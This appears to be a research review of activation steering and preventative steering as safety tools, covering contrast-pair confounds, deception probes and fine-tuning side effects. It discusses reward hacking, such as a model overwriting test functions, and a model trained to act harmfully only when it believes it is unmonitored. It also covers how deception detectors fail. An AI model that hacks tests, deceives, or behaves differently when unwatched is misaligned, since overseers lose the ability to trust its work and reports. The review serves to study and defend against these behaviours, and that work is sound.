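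In a small set, the writer has to balance the answers exactly rather than assign them at random. Twenty coin tosses split evenly only 18% of the time, and if "Yes" is the matching answer in 12 of 20 pairs, the mean still contains 0.2t. The same method works for any confound the writer has thought of. To balance length, for example, the behaviour text should be longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half.

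### Subject, wording and format

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested how a topic confound affects steering. For ten concepts, they built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. Each concept's steering vector was its mean activation minus the average over all concepts. With the skewed set, the steering score fell 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.849. Sampling error can't explain the loss, because both sets were the same size.

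When they removed the known topic direction from the vector, the score recovered to 0.583. Their own method can be used without identifying the confound. It keeps only the directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed set. This is promising for anyone who already has examples of several other concepts, but the method keeps 32 dimensions by default, which is too many to estimate reliably from a dozen pairs.

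A subject that both texts in a pair share, such as customer support, should do much less harm, since it mostly cancels out. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The researchers trained 2,000 probes, linear classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned from pairs in which the model repeats a true statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Repeating the experiment with a 70-billion-weight Llama model gave 71.0% and 4.5%. These percentages depend on how much the researchers varied each choice. The instructions ranged from white lies to forgery, whereas the datasets all consisted of factual statements.

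The differences between instruction pairs were large. Natarajan and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive text scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The three-pair example scores 0.94, counting the tie as half.) On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard instructions to "pretend" to be an honest or a deceptive person gave 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. They chose that pair after seeing the results, so the gain is an upper limit on what choosing a pair in advance would have achieved. When they used separate examples to choose one pair for all ten test sets, the average rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

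For reward hacking, this suggests that what the pairs contrast matters more than whether they mention code. Pairs about laziness, dishonesty and exploiting a metric could give three different directions, and only some of them may respond when a model overwrites its tests. The writer can't tell which direction they have from the label they gave the vector. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) makes a similar point about probes that developers present as deception detectors but effectively train to detect lies.

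The format of the pairs also matters. Hao and colleagues made vectors from multiple-choice pairs and applied them to 540 realistic questions, some asking for a choice and some open-ended. Steering made no clear difference on these questions, even though the same vectors worked on held-out multiple-choice questions. Vectors made from a single pair of written descriptions transferred poorly to the multiple-choice test, especially in the smaller model. A direction derived from short sentences about support tickets has to transfer across a similar difference in format before it can be used to score a page of Python.

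### Why perfect accuracy on held-out pairs proves little

Wu and Tang tested a direction on 20 held-back pairs, and it ordered all of them correctly. This kind of test rules out a direction that fits only the pairs used to make it. That is a real danger in a space with thousands of dimensions, where even a direction made from pure noise will normally put its own pairs in the right order. With all 20 correct, the true rate for such pairs is probably at least 86%.

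The held-back pairs have the same writer, style and habits as the pairs used to derive the vector. If the behaviour text is always longer, a vector that measures only length will get every held-back pair right. Applied to rollouts, it would pick out the long ones.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that directions derived from one set of pairs can be much less accurate on another dataset. They made deception directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 306 true statements, each paired with an honest and a deceptive instruction. Three of their five probes had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on held-back statements. The best probe scored 0.992 on a second dataset where, as in the original pairs, the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the instructions differed. On a third dataset, which cast the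 model as characters with a reason to lie and where the answers differed, the best probe scored 0.706.

Rollouts in reinforcement learning resemble the harder case, because an honest and a hacking rollout come from the same prompt and differ only in what the model writes. Larger models may do better, since Bajwa and Poesio cite an earlier probe that reached 0.964 on the same role-play data in a 70-billion-weight model. But the reward-hacking test beds described earlier use models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

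For a direction that represents high stakes, AUROC was also 0.20 to 0.28 lower on real conversations than on held-out synthetic pairs. On the role-play data, adding the deception vector made the model more likely to judge a transcript deceptive but hardly changed how deceptive its own answers were. A test of a hacking direction should therefore count how often the model hacks, rather than ask it whether a transcript contains a hack.

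### Vectors from a single example

Some researchers avoid averaging. Like Meek and colleagues, they find a vector by gradient descent, but they use only one prompt and optimize the vector to make a chosen response more or less likely. This method needs neither a contrast pair nor a second example to cancel out noise.

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports on a model that had learned to choose harmful actions only when a scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector the researchers tested, found from a single scenario in which the model behaved well, switched 93% of the model's harmless choices to harmful ones when added, and 83% of its harmful choices to harmless ones when subtracted. In another experiment, on refusal, success varied widely with the training example even though all other settings stayed the same.

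*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) deals with this by choosing an example on which a model that handles images and text is near the limit of its knowledge, and so doesn't give consistently right or wrong answers. The resulting vector also reduced hallucinations on new inputs.

One example can therefore be enough if there is a separate way to select a good one. Turner and colleagues selected their single-pair vectors by trying pairs until some worked. For reward hacking, a researcher can select a vector before training starts by adding each candidate to the model and seeing which ones make it hack more. Testing for less hacking would show little at that stage, because an untrained model almost never hacks in the LeetCode environment.

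### Who or what should write the pairs?

A person can write pairs before the model misbehaves and balance them by hand, but the model would probably never have written those sentences. Another model can easily generate the 100 or so pairs at which directions tend to stabilize, but if one generator wrote them all from one prompt, they may share its patterns. Pairs from the model's own rollouts match the text that training will produce, but they require labels and a model that already misbehaves. They can also carry confounds from the situation, as when Meek and colleagues' vector also encouraged the model to submit its work.

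*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives the closest comparison of text written on instruction with natural misbehaviour. Probes trained on a model's spontaneous deception were almost perfect at recognising its instructed deception. But probes trained on instructed deception were worse at recognising spontaneous deception than probes trained on spontaneous deception, and did no better than chance at telling fabrication and omission from honesty. However, the directions from instructed deception generally worked better for steering.

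This fits the distinction between causing a behaviour and detecting it. A vector derived from pairs about blatant cheating may push a model strongly and cleanly towards cheating, yet fail to detect the subtler form that a model finds for itself. If the same is true of reward hacking, written pairs are more likely to work for methods that add the vector than for methods that use it to score or sort rollouts.

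### Controls that expose a bad set

Each of the usual controls can detect some errors and not others.

| Control | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs in the same style | A direction that fits only its own pairs | Confounds that the new pairs share |
| Directions from resampled pairs | Sampling error | All confounds |
| Reversed sign | Damage that pushes behaviour the same way under either sign | Confounds, which reverse along with the behaviour |
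| Random direction | Effects of adding any vector of that length | Effects that many meaningful directions have in common |
| Placebo direction | Effects of the recipe and the writer's style | Confounds found only in the real pairs |
| Labelled outputs from the real task | A direction that doesn't carry over | Outputs unlike those the model has produced so far |

Resampling means drawing repeated subsets from the pairs, or writing a fresh set, and comparing the resulting directions. It works well for measuring noise but can be badly misleading about confounds. In the illustration above, two independent sets of 80 clean pairs would give directions with a cosine of about 0.95. If every behaviour text were longer than its counterpart, the cosine would be 0.98, so the confounded pairs would look more stable because both sets share the length difference.

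Reversing a vector's sign is a good test of whether it merely disrupts the model. Bajwa and Poesio found that strong steering in either direction made the model more likely to judge that a role-play transcript was deceptive, which a true deception direction shouldn't do. The model that misbehaved when unmonitored is a clearer example. Its creators had earlier computed a difference of means from prompts on which it behaved well, and both adding and subtracting that vector led it to choose harmful actions. However, the test requires a behavior that can become either more or less frequent. Subtracting a vector can't visibly lower a hack rate of 0.09%, so the researcher needs a task on which the model hacks some of the time.

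Side effects show that comparison with a random direction is a weak test. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards dozens of behaviours and scored the results for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points. Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Most of these side effects followed a few common patterns, one of which, roughly the difference between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for 64% of the variance in the effects.

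A direction could therefore reduce hacking for reasons unrelated to hacking. Overwriting run_tests() takes extra lines of code, so a vector that makes answers terser might lower the hack rate while a random vector has no effect. A placebo direction might reveal this because it comes from coherent text by the same writer, so it reflects the same habits and may activate the same common patterns. The best placebo pairs differ in the suspected confound but not in the behaviour. To test for an effect of length, for example, the writer can contrast long and short honest answers.

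The placebo has to go through the same steering or training as the real direction. A low cosine between the two isn't enough, because similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects in experiments by Ong and colleagues. One placebo also gives little evidence of how unusual the real result is. If the real direction were no better than the placebos, it would still outperform a single one half the time. To bring that chance down to 5%, it would have to outperform all of 19 placebos. Testing that many is practical when steering a frozen model, but not when each requires several training runs.

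To detect a confound that nobody has thought of, a researcher can score outputs from the real task and read the highest-scoring ones. This is how Natarajan and colleagues noticed that their standard probe flagged harmless fiction. In a GRPO run, a researcher could do the same every few steps, as long as someone or something other than the direction decides which rollouts are hacks.

### Varying the pairs and retraining

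None of these studies trained a separate model with each of several sets of pairs, so they don't show how much the choice of pairs affects the outcome of training. The effect could be smaller than in steering if the weights adapt to any vector with roughly the right content. It could be larger, since training applies the same error at every step and gives the model time to exploit it.

A direct test would have several people each write 20 pairs from the same description of reward hacking, along with placebo sets. Each set would supply the direction for at least three GRPO runs with different seeds. If hack rates differed more between writers than between seeds, the result would depend on who wrote the pairs. Testing only one set could not rule this out, however many seeds it used.

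## Does adding the direction during fine-tuning prevent a trait, and what else does it change?

Preventative steering can stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait during training, but how well it works depends on the trait, and it also has unintended effects on other behaviour. Almost all the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. All of it uses vectors from an automated pipeline, with prompts written by a language model, rather than vectors from authored pairs.

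### The procedure

The pipeline comes from earlier work by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who call the results persona vectors. Grant and colleagues describe how they used it for an "evil" trait:

1. The model answers a set of questions twice, under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). One begins "You are an evil assistant" and continues with one of five more detailed instructions. The other says "You are a helpful assistant."
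2. A second model scores both answers for malice from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a question only if the "evil" answer scores at least 50 and the "helpful" one scores below 50.
3. They compute v from the answers they kept, as a difference of means.
4. They fine-tune a LoRA adapter on data that would teach the trait. At every token, they replace the activation h at one layer with h + εv, where ε is the steering strength. Training cannot change v.
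5. They remove v and test the model.

Adding a trait's direction v during fine-tuning is meant to reduce how much of the trait the weights learn, on the assumption that fine-tuning changes the weights only as much as it must to fit the data. Suppose that fitting a set of malicious answers requires moving the activations 3 units along v. Without steering, the weights have to produce all 3. If the added vector supplies 2, the weights need to produce only 1, which remains after the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 5, the weights have to produce −2, and the finished model is less malicious than it was before training. Subtracting 2 during training would make the finished model more malicious than training without steering, because the weights would have to produce 5. Real models may not behave like this simple sum.

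The usual alternative is inference-time steering, which subtracts the vector every time the finished model runs. Preventative steering needs no such permanent interference.

### How much of a trait it prevents

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers to ordinary questions, then had a judge model score its new answers for malice. When the training data were moderately malicious, steering at strength 2 lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3. With extreme data, the same strength lowered it from 91.7 to 33.3, and strength 9 lowered it to 2.8. The effect depended on which vector was used. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

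Results for other traits varied widely. At strength 2, sycophancy fell from 94.1 to 37.2, but hallucination (making up information) fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. In Qwen3-4B, the hallucination vector barely reduced hallucination even at strength 3 (99.2 to 98.5). At the same strength, however, a vector for talking like a pirate reduced pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5.

The vectors also affect one another's traits, but unequally. At strength 5, the evil vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2 in a model being fine-tuned to be sycophantic. At the same strength, the sycophancy vector lowered malice only from 91.7 to 81.4.

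Malice scores also depended on the system prompt. The main tests used the same system prompt as training. With the model's default prompt instead, the steered model's score dropped from 33.3 to 4.8, while the unsteered model's fell by only about 7 points. This means that much of the malice the vector didn't prevent appeared only with the training prompt.

Preventative steering can also remove a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model that had learned extreme malice and kept training it on the same data. Its malice score ended 61 points lower with steering than without.

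### What else the model fails to learn

The capital-letters test mentioned earlier shows how selective the method is. The table gives Grant and colleagues' results after they trained the model on malicious answers in capitals.

| Steering strength | Malice score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
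| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

At strength 1, steering blocks about a third of the malice and almost none of the capitals. At strength 3, it blocks 80% of the malice and 88% of the capitals, even though capital letters have nothing to do with evil. No setting in the table blocks most of the malice without also blocking capitals.

The trade-off looks different when the harmful training data covers a narrow subject. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adding an evil vector at strength 5 during fine-tuning cut the rate of these answers by 96.6% on average. With the bad legal advice, the rate fell from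 25.3% to 1.0%.

Adding the vector also kept the model from learning much of the narrow behaviour in the training data. Bad legal advice fell from 22.7% to 3.9% of answers and bad medical advice from 51.7% to 29.7%, while insecure code stayed at about 51%. Kaczér and colleagues consider the reduction a drawback because they want companies that offer fine-tuning to be able to let customers teach models unusual behaviour. It would be useful to someone who also wants to prevent the bad advice.

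The steered model could still learn harmless tasks. It learned arithmetic with swapped operators about as well as the unsteered model and did better on reading questions in Faroese, averaging 48.9% against 40.7% over five runs. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may prevent overfitting, but they didn't test this.

Steering with a weaker vector can harm coherence more than steering with a stronger one. When a model was trained on insecure code without steering, 19% of its answers to general questions were incoherent. The share was 55% with steering at strength 1 and 3% at strength 5. Each figure comes from a single run.

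### Learning new facts

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested whether the method interferes with learning something useful. They expected that teaching a model new facts would also make it hallucinate more. A true statement that was absent from the model's earlier training is as unfamiliar to it as an invented one, so training on such statements may make the model more likely to make unsupported claims.

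Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and turned each into 20 short question-and-answer conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these conversations raised its accuracy on new wordings of the questions from about 6% to 93%.

Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back down to its baseline score of about 20 out of 100. Inference-time steering needed a coefficient of 2.0 to do this, and accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering needed 1.25, and accuracy was 79%. Inference-time steering also lowered scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU, while preventative steering preserved them.

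This is good evidence that preventative steering is the better of the two ways to use this vector. But the model lost 14 of the 87 points it had gained, about a sixth, so Chen and Arditi are generous in calling the side effects minor. They don't report a control vector, so the loss could come from this particular direction or from adding any vector of that size.

### Training on data with nothing to prevent

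Someone who doesn't know whether a dataset will teach a trait may steer just in case. Chen and Arditi tried this with two harmless datasets, one of correct medical answers and one of answers the model had generated itself. They used vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

Without steering, neither dataset gave the model any of the three traits. With steering, malice stayed at zero, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual low levels to about zero. MMLU scores hardly changed.

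The self-generated answers are more revealing because they already match what the model would write, which leaves almost nothing to learn from them. Training can still adjust the weights to cancel the vector, and this adjustment remains after the vector is removed. In the earlier sum, the target is 0 and the vector adds 2, so training makes the weights contribute −2.

The process that reduces sycophancy and hallucination should also cancel anything else the vector contains. For example, if the vector has the length confound described in the previous section, preventative steering could teach the model to write less, regardless of the training data. No study has yet tested this with a deliberately flawed vector.

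### A safety audit of three models

MMLU can't detect changes in what a model is willing to do. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whether steered models still refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination and steered against the same trait at one layer, with coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Without steering, the fine-tuned models had trait scores between 89 and 100.

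Their main measure was attack success on HarmBench, the share of the benchmark's harmful requests that the model fulfils. A lower share means a safer model.

| Vector | Model | Trait score at 3 | Attack success at 0 | Attack success at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2% | 6.3% |
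| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 48% | 48% |

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. Most of the change in attack success came at coefficients up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96 in every model. In Llama, attack success fell to 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose to 22.0%.

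Scores on StrongREJECT, which measures how much a model's answers help with harmful requests, also fell. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a third benchmark, the improvement stopped early. The smaller Qwen model still complied with 25–30% of these prompts and the larger one with 37–43%.

Sycophancy steering had mixed results across the three models. In the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench score didn't change, StrongREJECT improved from 67% to 61%, and compliance on XSTest worsened from 42% to 59%. In the smaller Qwen model, HarmBench and StrongREJECT improved, while XSTest got slightly worse. In Llama, HarmBench got worse and XSTest improved from 8.5% to about 6.5%.

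Some of this disagreement may be noise, since each point in the audit comes from one training run. The HarmBench percentages are also consistent with a set of only 159 requests. If that is the size, Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9%, which Tang and colleagues describe as a 46% relative increase, would be a change from 13 successes to 19. The 17-point jump on XSTest is too large for prompt sampling to explain, but another training run might not repeat it.

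MMLU varied by no more than 2.1 points within any series of runs, and the text stayed coherent. Checking only those two measures would have missed the side effects of steering, even in the model where attack success fell by 85 points.

### Did steering add refusals or only preserve them?

Tang and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning data seem to have damaged refusals. Without steering, the models fulfilled 61%, 72% and 91% of the HarmBench requests after training on hallucination data, and 8%, 20% and 48% after training on sycophancy data. Much of the fall in attack success may therefore have come from the hallucination vector blocking that damage, rather than from an improvement in safety.

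If so, the hallucination data taught the models both to make things up and to comply with harmful requests, and steering blocked the compliance more than the making things up. This would resemble the result with capital letters. The audit doesn't report attack success for the models before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether steering kept refusals at their original level or raised them above it.

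Another possibility is that the hallucination vector itself partly encodes declining to answer. When a question is likely to elicit a made-up answer, the honest response is often "I don't know." The pairs used to derive the vector would then differ in whether the response answers the question, as well as in whether it is true. Training that cancels such a vector would make the model decline more often.

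A vector that pushes a model towards "I don't know" could also push it towards "I won't help with that". The evidence comes from steering finished models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, but steering along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike.

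*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) also reports that some components of a model encode both hallucination and refusal. But in its experiments, making models more truthful weakened their refusals, the opposite of what happened in the audit. The overlap is a reason to expect that changing one will change the other, but it doesn't show whether the other will increase or decrease.

The audit did not include a control vector, which would help separate these explanations. If adding a sycophancy vector while training on hallucination data reduced attack success just as much, the effect would not depend on anything specific to hallucination. XSTest is designed mainly to detect when models refuse harmless requests, but the audit used only its unsafe prompts, so a model that refused nearly everything would have done very well.

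### Why one study controlled hallucination and the other didn't

The two studies seem to contradict each other on whether the method works at all for hallucination. Chen and Arditi reduced hallucination to baseline in Qwen2.5-7B with a coefficient of 1.25. Tang and colleagues used the same model, pipeline, and coefficient, but hallucination was still above 96.

Differences in the training data probably explain part of the gap. Training on true facts raises hallucination only as a side effect, while the audit's data train it directly. The studies also differed in how much they steered, with Chen and Arditi steering at every layer and Tang and colleagues at one. Grant and colleagues' weak result for hallucination also came from steering one layer. Steering every layer while training on the audit's data would be an easy way to find out which difference matters, but neither study did this.

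Steering every layer might also change refusals more. Chen and Arditi measured only hallucination, the new facts and MMLU, so they would not have seen this. An increase in refusals could explain some of the lost facts, because a model that has learned a fact but refuses to state it scores the same as one that never learned it. Counting how many of the wrong answers are refusals would distinguish the two cases.

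On present evidence, preventative steering during supervised fine-tuning works well against malice and sycophancy if the strength is high enough, but it is unreliable against hallucination. Stable MMLU scores make general damage unlikely. They are no evidence that the method changes only the target trait, because MMLU doesn't measure the side effects that researchers have found: failure to learn to use capital letters, shifts in refusals, and changes in other traits.

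### A warning from reinforcement learning

Kaczér and colleagues also tried preventative steering with GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 grade-school maths problems, rewarding it for the right answer and the right format, and tested it on 100 others. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO | 90.7% |
| GRPO with the evil vector, strength 1 | 66.0% |
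| GRPO with the evil vector, strength 5 | 38.3% |

At strength 1, the model did not improve on average, and at strength 5 it got much worse. The standard deviation across runs was about 10 points at both strengths. The training problems contained no malice for steering to prevent, so it could only do harm here. In supervised fine-tuning, the same method at strength 5 had preserved performance on harmless tasks, though in a larger model.

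A likely reason is that in GRPO the model learns from its own answers, so if the vector makes them worse, there are few good ones to reinforce. The reward collapsed in the steered run that Kaczér and colleagues plot.

A reward-hacking vector could cause the opposite problem. Steering towards hacking would make the model exploit the loophole more often while it samples, and GRPO would reward it for doing so. In the LeetCode environment, where the untrained model almost never hacks, the model might find the loophole far sooner with the vector than without it. The method would then work only if the hacking disappeared when the vector was removed, which the maths experiment didn't test.

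## Does it work through activations or through gradients?

Preventative steering changes activations, but training changes weights only by following gradients. Any effect that remains after the vector is removed must therefore come from a change in the gradients, but it is unclear which change matters. The vector might reverse training's push along the vector's own direction, or it might change which errors the model makes and therefore the gradient in thousands of other directions.

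If the method works entirely through the push along the vector, a vector derived from a few written pairs has to match a direction that training would have used. If the method works by changing the errors, the vector may only need to produce the behaviour when added.

All the experiments below use supervised fine-tuning. Their directions come from answers that models wrote, or from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, rather than from authored contrast pairs.

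### A model with one activation

The previous section's example of compensation left out the loss. Suppose a model has a single activation, h, which starts at 0, and the loss is (h − 2)², so the model fits its training data best at h = 2. Adding a vector ε makes the activation w + ε, where w is the part the weights supply, and training changes w until w + ε = 2.

| Added vector, ε | Loss at the start | Push on the activation at the start | What the weights learn |
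|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9 | +6 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | +4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | +2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Adding 1 and adding 3 give the same starting loss but push the weights in opposite directions. You can therefore tell what the weights will learn from the slope of the loss, but not from its size.

The same relation holds in a real model. Suppose εv enters the residual stream at every token position. Raising ε a little moves every activation a little along v, and each movement changes the loss by its dot product with the activation gradient. Adding up the positions gives

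dL/dε = Σₜ ⟨∇ₜL, v⟩

where ∇ₜL is the activation gradient at token t. Training moves against the gradient, so the total push along v is −dL/dε. As long as a stronger vector would lower the loss, the push is positive and training amplifies the trait. Once a stronger vector would raise the loss, the push is negative and training attenuates the trait. The loss is lowest where the sum is zero, which is why the push changes sign there.

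This identity is exact, but it describes activations, which training can change only through weights that all tokens share. Grant and colleagues checked the connection by taking one gradient step on each of 100 malicious training sequences, with and without the "evil" vector. Compared with the ordinary step, the step with the vector turned later activations away from the "evil" direction in 88% of sequences at layer 16 and in all of them at layers 20 and 24.

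### How steering changes the push

To measure the push before training, Grant and colleagues compute the cosine between the direction in which training would move each activation and the trait's vector, then average over tokens:

C = average of cos(−∇ₜL, v)

A positive C means training would amplify the trait. Across 200 malicious sequences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, C along the "evil" vector was 0.0122 at layer 20. Adding the vector at strength 2 lowered C to −0.0214, so training would instead push against the trait. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training and removes the request afterwards, lowered C only to 0.0023. With neutral prompts, C was 0.0145.

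These numbers are small. A cosine of 0.0122 means that, on average, a little over 1% of the gradient's length lies along the "evil" direction. The component at a single token can be much larger, but it can be positive or negative, so most of it cancels in the average.

Training also pushed against a random vector of the same length, and more strongly than against the "evil" vector. This follows from the identity, since moving the activations in an arbitrary direction usually raises the loss, and training then pushes them back. But training had not been pushing along the random direction before, so there was no push to reverse. Only the "evil" vector reversed the push along the "evil" direction. In three other models, C along the "evil" vector also turned negative when that vector was applied and stayed positive when a random one was.

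Two further results match the one-activation model. The first is that the steered model overshot. After training, with no vector added, its average projection on the "evil" direction was 7.0 units below the original model's, while the undefended model's was 5.7 units above it. This corresponds to the last row of the table, where too strong a vector leaves the weights on the far side of zero.

The other concerns the starting point. In the example, the end point depends on ε and the data, but not on where w begins. When Grant and colleagues steered the already malicious model described in the previous section, each strength produced a reduction within 2.8 points of the amount it prevented in a fresh model.

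The push away from malice also faded as the weights adapted. With the vector present, C went from −0.0226 to −0.0040 over the run. With the vector removed from the same weights, C rose from 0.0122 to 0.0308, a growing push towards malice. Continuing to train on the same data without the vector would probably bring the trait back.

However, Grant and colleagues calculate that less than 8% of the total change the vector makes to the gradient lies along the "evil" direction. A principal component analysis of the change found one dominant component, which accounted for 65.2% of the squared size but had a cosine of only 0.254 with the "evil" vector.

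### Editing the gradient directly

Grant and colleagues edited that small part during training to find out whether it matters. At every layer and token, they took the component of the activation gradient along the "evil" vector and either forced it to attenuate the trait, forced it to amplify the trait, or removed it. These runs lasted one epoch (one pass through the data) instead of the usual three. The table gives malice scores out of 100.

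| Data and defence | Direction edited | No edit | Forced to attenuate | Forced to amplify | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, none | Evil | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Malicious, none | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Malicious, steering | Evil | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Malicious, inoculation | Evil | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary, none | Evil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

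Forcing the component to attenuate almost eliminated malice, and forcing it to amplify made a model malicious on data that contained no malice. The same edits along a random direction had no effect. The push along the "evil" direction can therefore control what the model learns.

However, removing the component had no effect on the undefended model, which still learned to be malicious. The model must therefore be able to learn this behaviour without a push along that direction.

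Forcing a sign is a much larger intervention than removing a component, which helps explain the contrast. Suppose the push along v at five tokens is +3, −2, +1, −3 and +2, for a total of +1. Removing the component changes the total to 0, while forcing it to attenuate makes every term negative, for a total of −11. The score of 0.5 therefore shows the effect a strong, one-sided push can have. Preventative steering exerts a weaker push that also fades.

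The steering row shows roughly how much of the defence depends on the vector's own direction. Steering lowered malice by 66.4 points (from 90.0 to 23.6) with the component intact and by 46.4 points (from 89.6 to 43.2) with it removed, so about 70% of the effect remained. This split is imprecise because edits along a random direction moved the steered model's score by up to 7 points, but most of the defence seems to come from the vector's effect on the rest of the gradient.

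### When forcing the sign breaks the model

Forced amplification badly damaged the models' coherence. On malicious data, coherence fell from 89.4 to 31.0. The model that turned malicious on ordinary data scored 97.7, but its coherence was 47.5 and it often produced broken text.

Forced attenuation did little damage in one epoch, with coherence at 81.8, but after three epochs the model produced a stream of unconnected words. Its average projection on the "evil" direction fell from −22.8 to −859.8. The projection moved to about −30 under ordinary steering and stayed there.

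In ordinary steering, the error shrinks as the weights compensate for the vector, so the push weakens. Forcing the sign instead applies the same push at every step, however far the activations have already moved. Ordinary steering can also collapse the model if the vector is large enough. At strength 100, it ended at −862.0, with a coherence of zero. Both collapsed models had malice scores near zero, so a low trait score is meaningful only if the model can still write.

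### Whether the vector explains the trait away

In a popular account of both defences, the vector or prompt already makes malicious text likely, so the loss is lower and the weights have less of the trait left to learn. Grant and colleagues tested this by measuring the loss on the malicious responses before training.

| Present during training | Loss before training | C | Malice after training |
|---|---|---|---|
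| Nothing | 3.703 | 0.0122 | 91.7 |
| "Evil" vector, strength 2 | 3.968 | −0.0214 | 33.3 |
| "Evil" prompts, one of three at random | 3.358 | 0.0023 | 31.6 |

The prompts lowered the loss, which fits the account, but the vector raised it by about as much as a random vector (3.938) that prevented almost nothing. The two defences still ended with nearly the same malice score.

The vector lowered the loss at strengths up to 1, with a minimum at 0.75. C changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75, close to where the identity predicts. The match isn't exact because C averages cosines, which gives small gradients the same weight as large ones. Past the minimum, the loss rose while the defence kept improving, up to strength 9.

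The one-activation model predicts that the weights learn nothing at the minimum and overshoot beyond it. That prediction fails at strength 1, where the push along the vector had already reversed but the trained model still reached a malice score of 63.3. This agrees with the results of the gradient edits. Cancelling the push along one direction still lets the model learn the trait through others, so a successful defence has to reverse that push strongly or change the gradient elsewhere.

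### How inoculation prompting differs from steering

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) argue that a prompt that elicits the trait brings the model's behavior closer to the training data, so training puts less pressure on the model to express the trait in general. They found that only prompts with the right meaning work, and suggest that the model may learn to show the trait only when something in the context triggers it.

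A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar theory on responses with two traits, such as playfulness and brevity. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model ended up almost as playful as after ordinary training, but with almost none of the brevity. How strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted how much training would change that trait. In one case, the prompt brought out more of the trait than the training responses contained, and the model ended training with less of it than it started with. The last row of the one-activation table shows the same overshoot with a vector instead of a prompt.

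Evidence from the first training step supports the same conclusion. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calculated how far the first update would move Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. An inoculating prompt reduced this movement, and a scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not train these models to the end, so the result applies only to the first update.

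Two interventions with similar average effects on the activations can change the weights in different ways. To test whether an inoculation prompt is equivalent to a steering vector, Grant and colleagues averaged the shift that the prompts cause in the activations and added it as a vector at every layer. The vector defended even better than the prompts (a malice score of 13.0 against 31.6), but through different gradients. The average cosine between its gradient and the prompts' gradient was 0.428, lower than the 0.665 between the prompts' gradient and that of undefended training. Adding the vector at all 28 layers may have exaggerated the difference, since a shift added at one layer carries through to the next.

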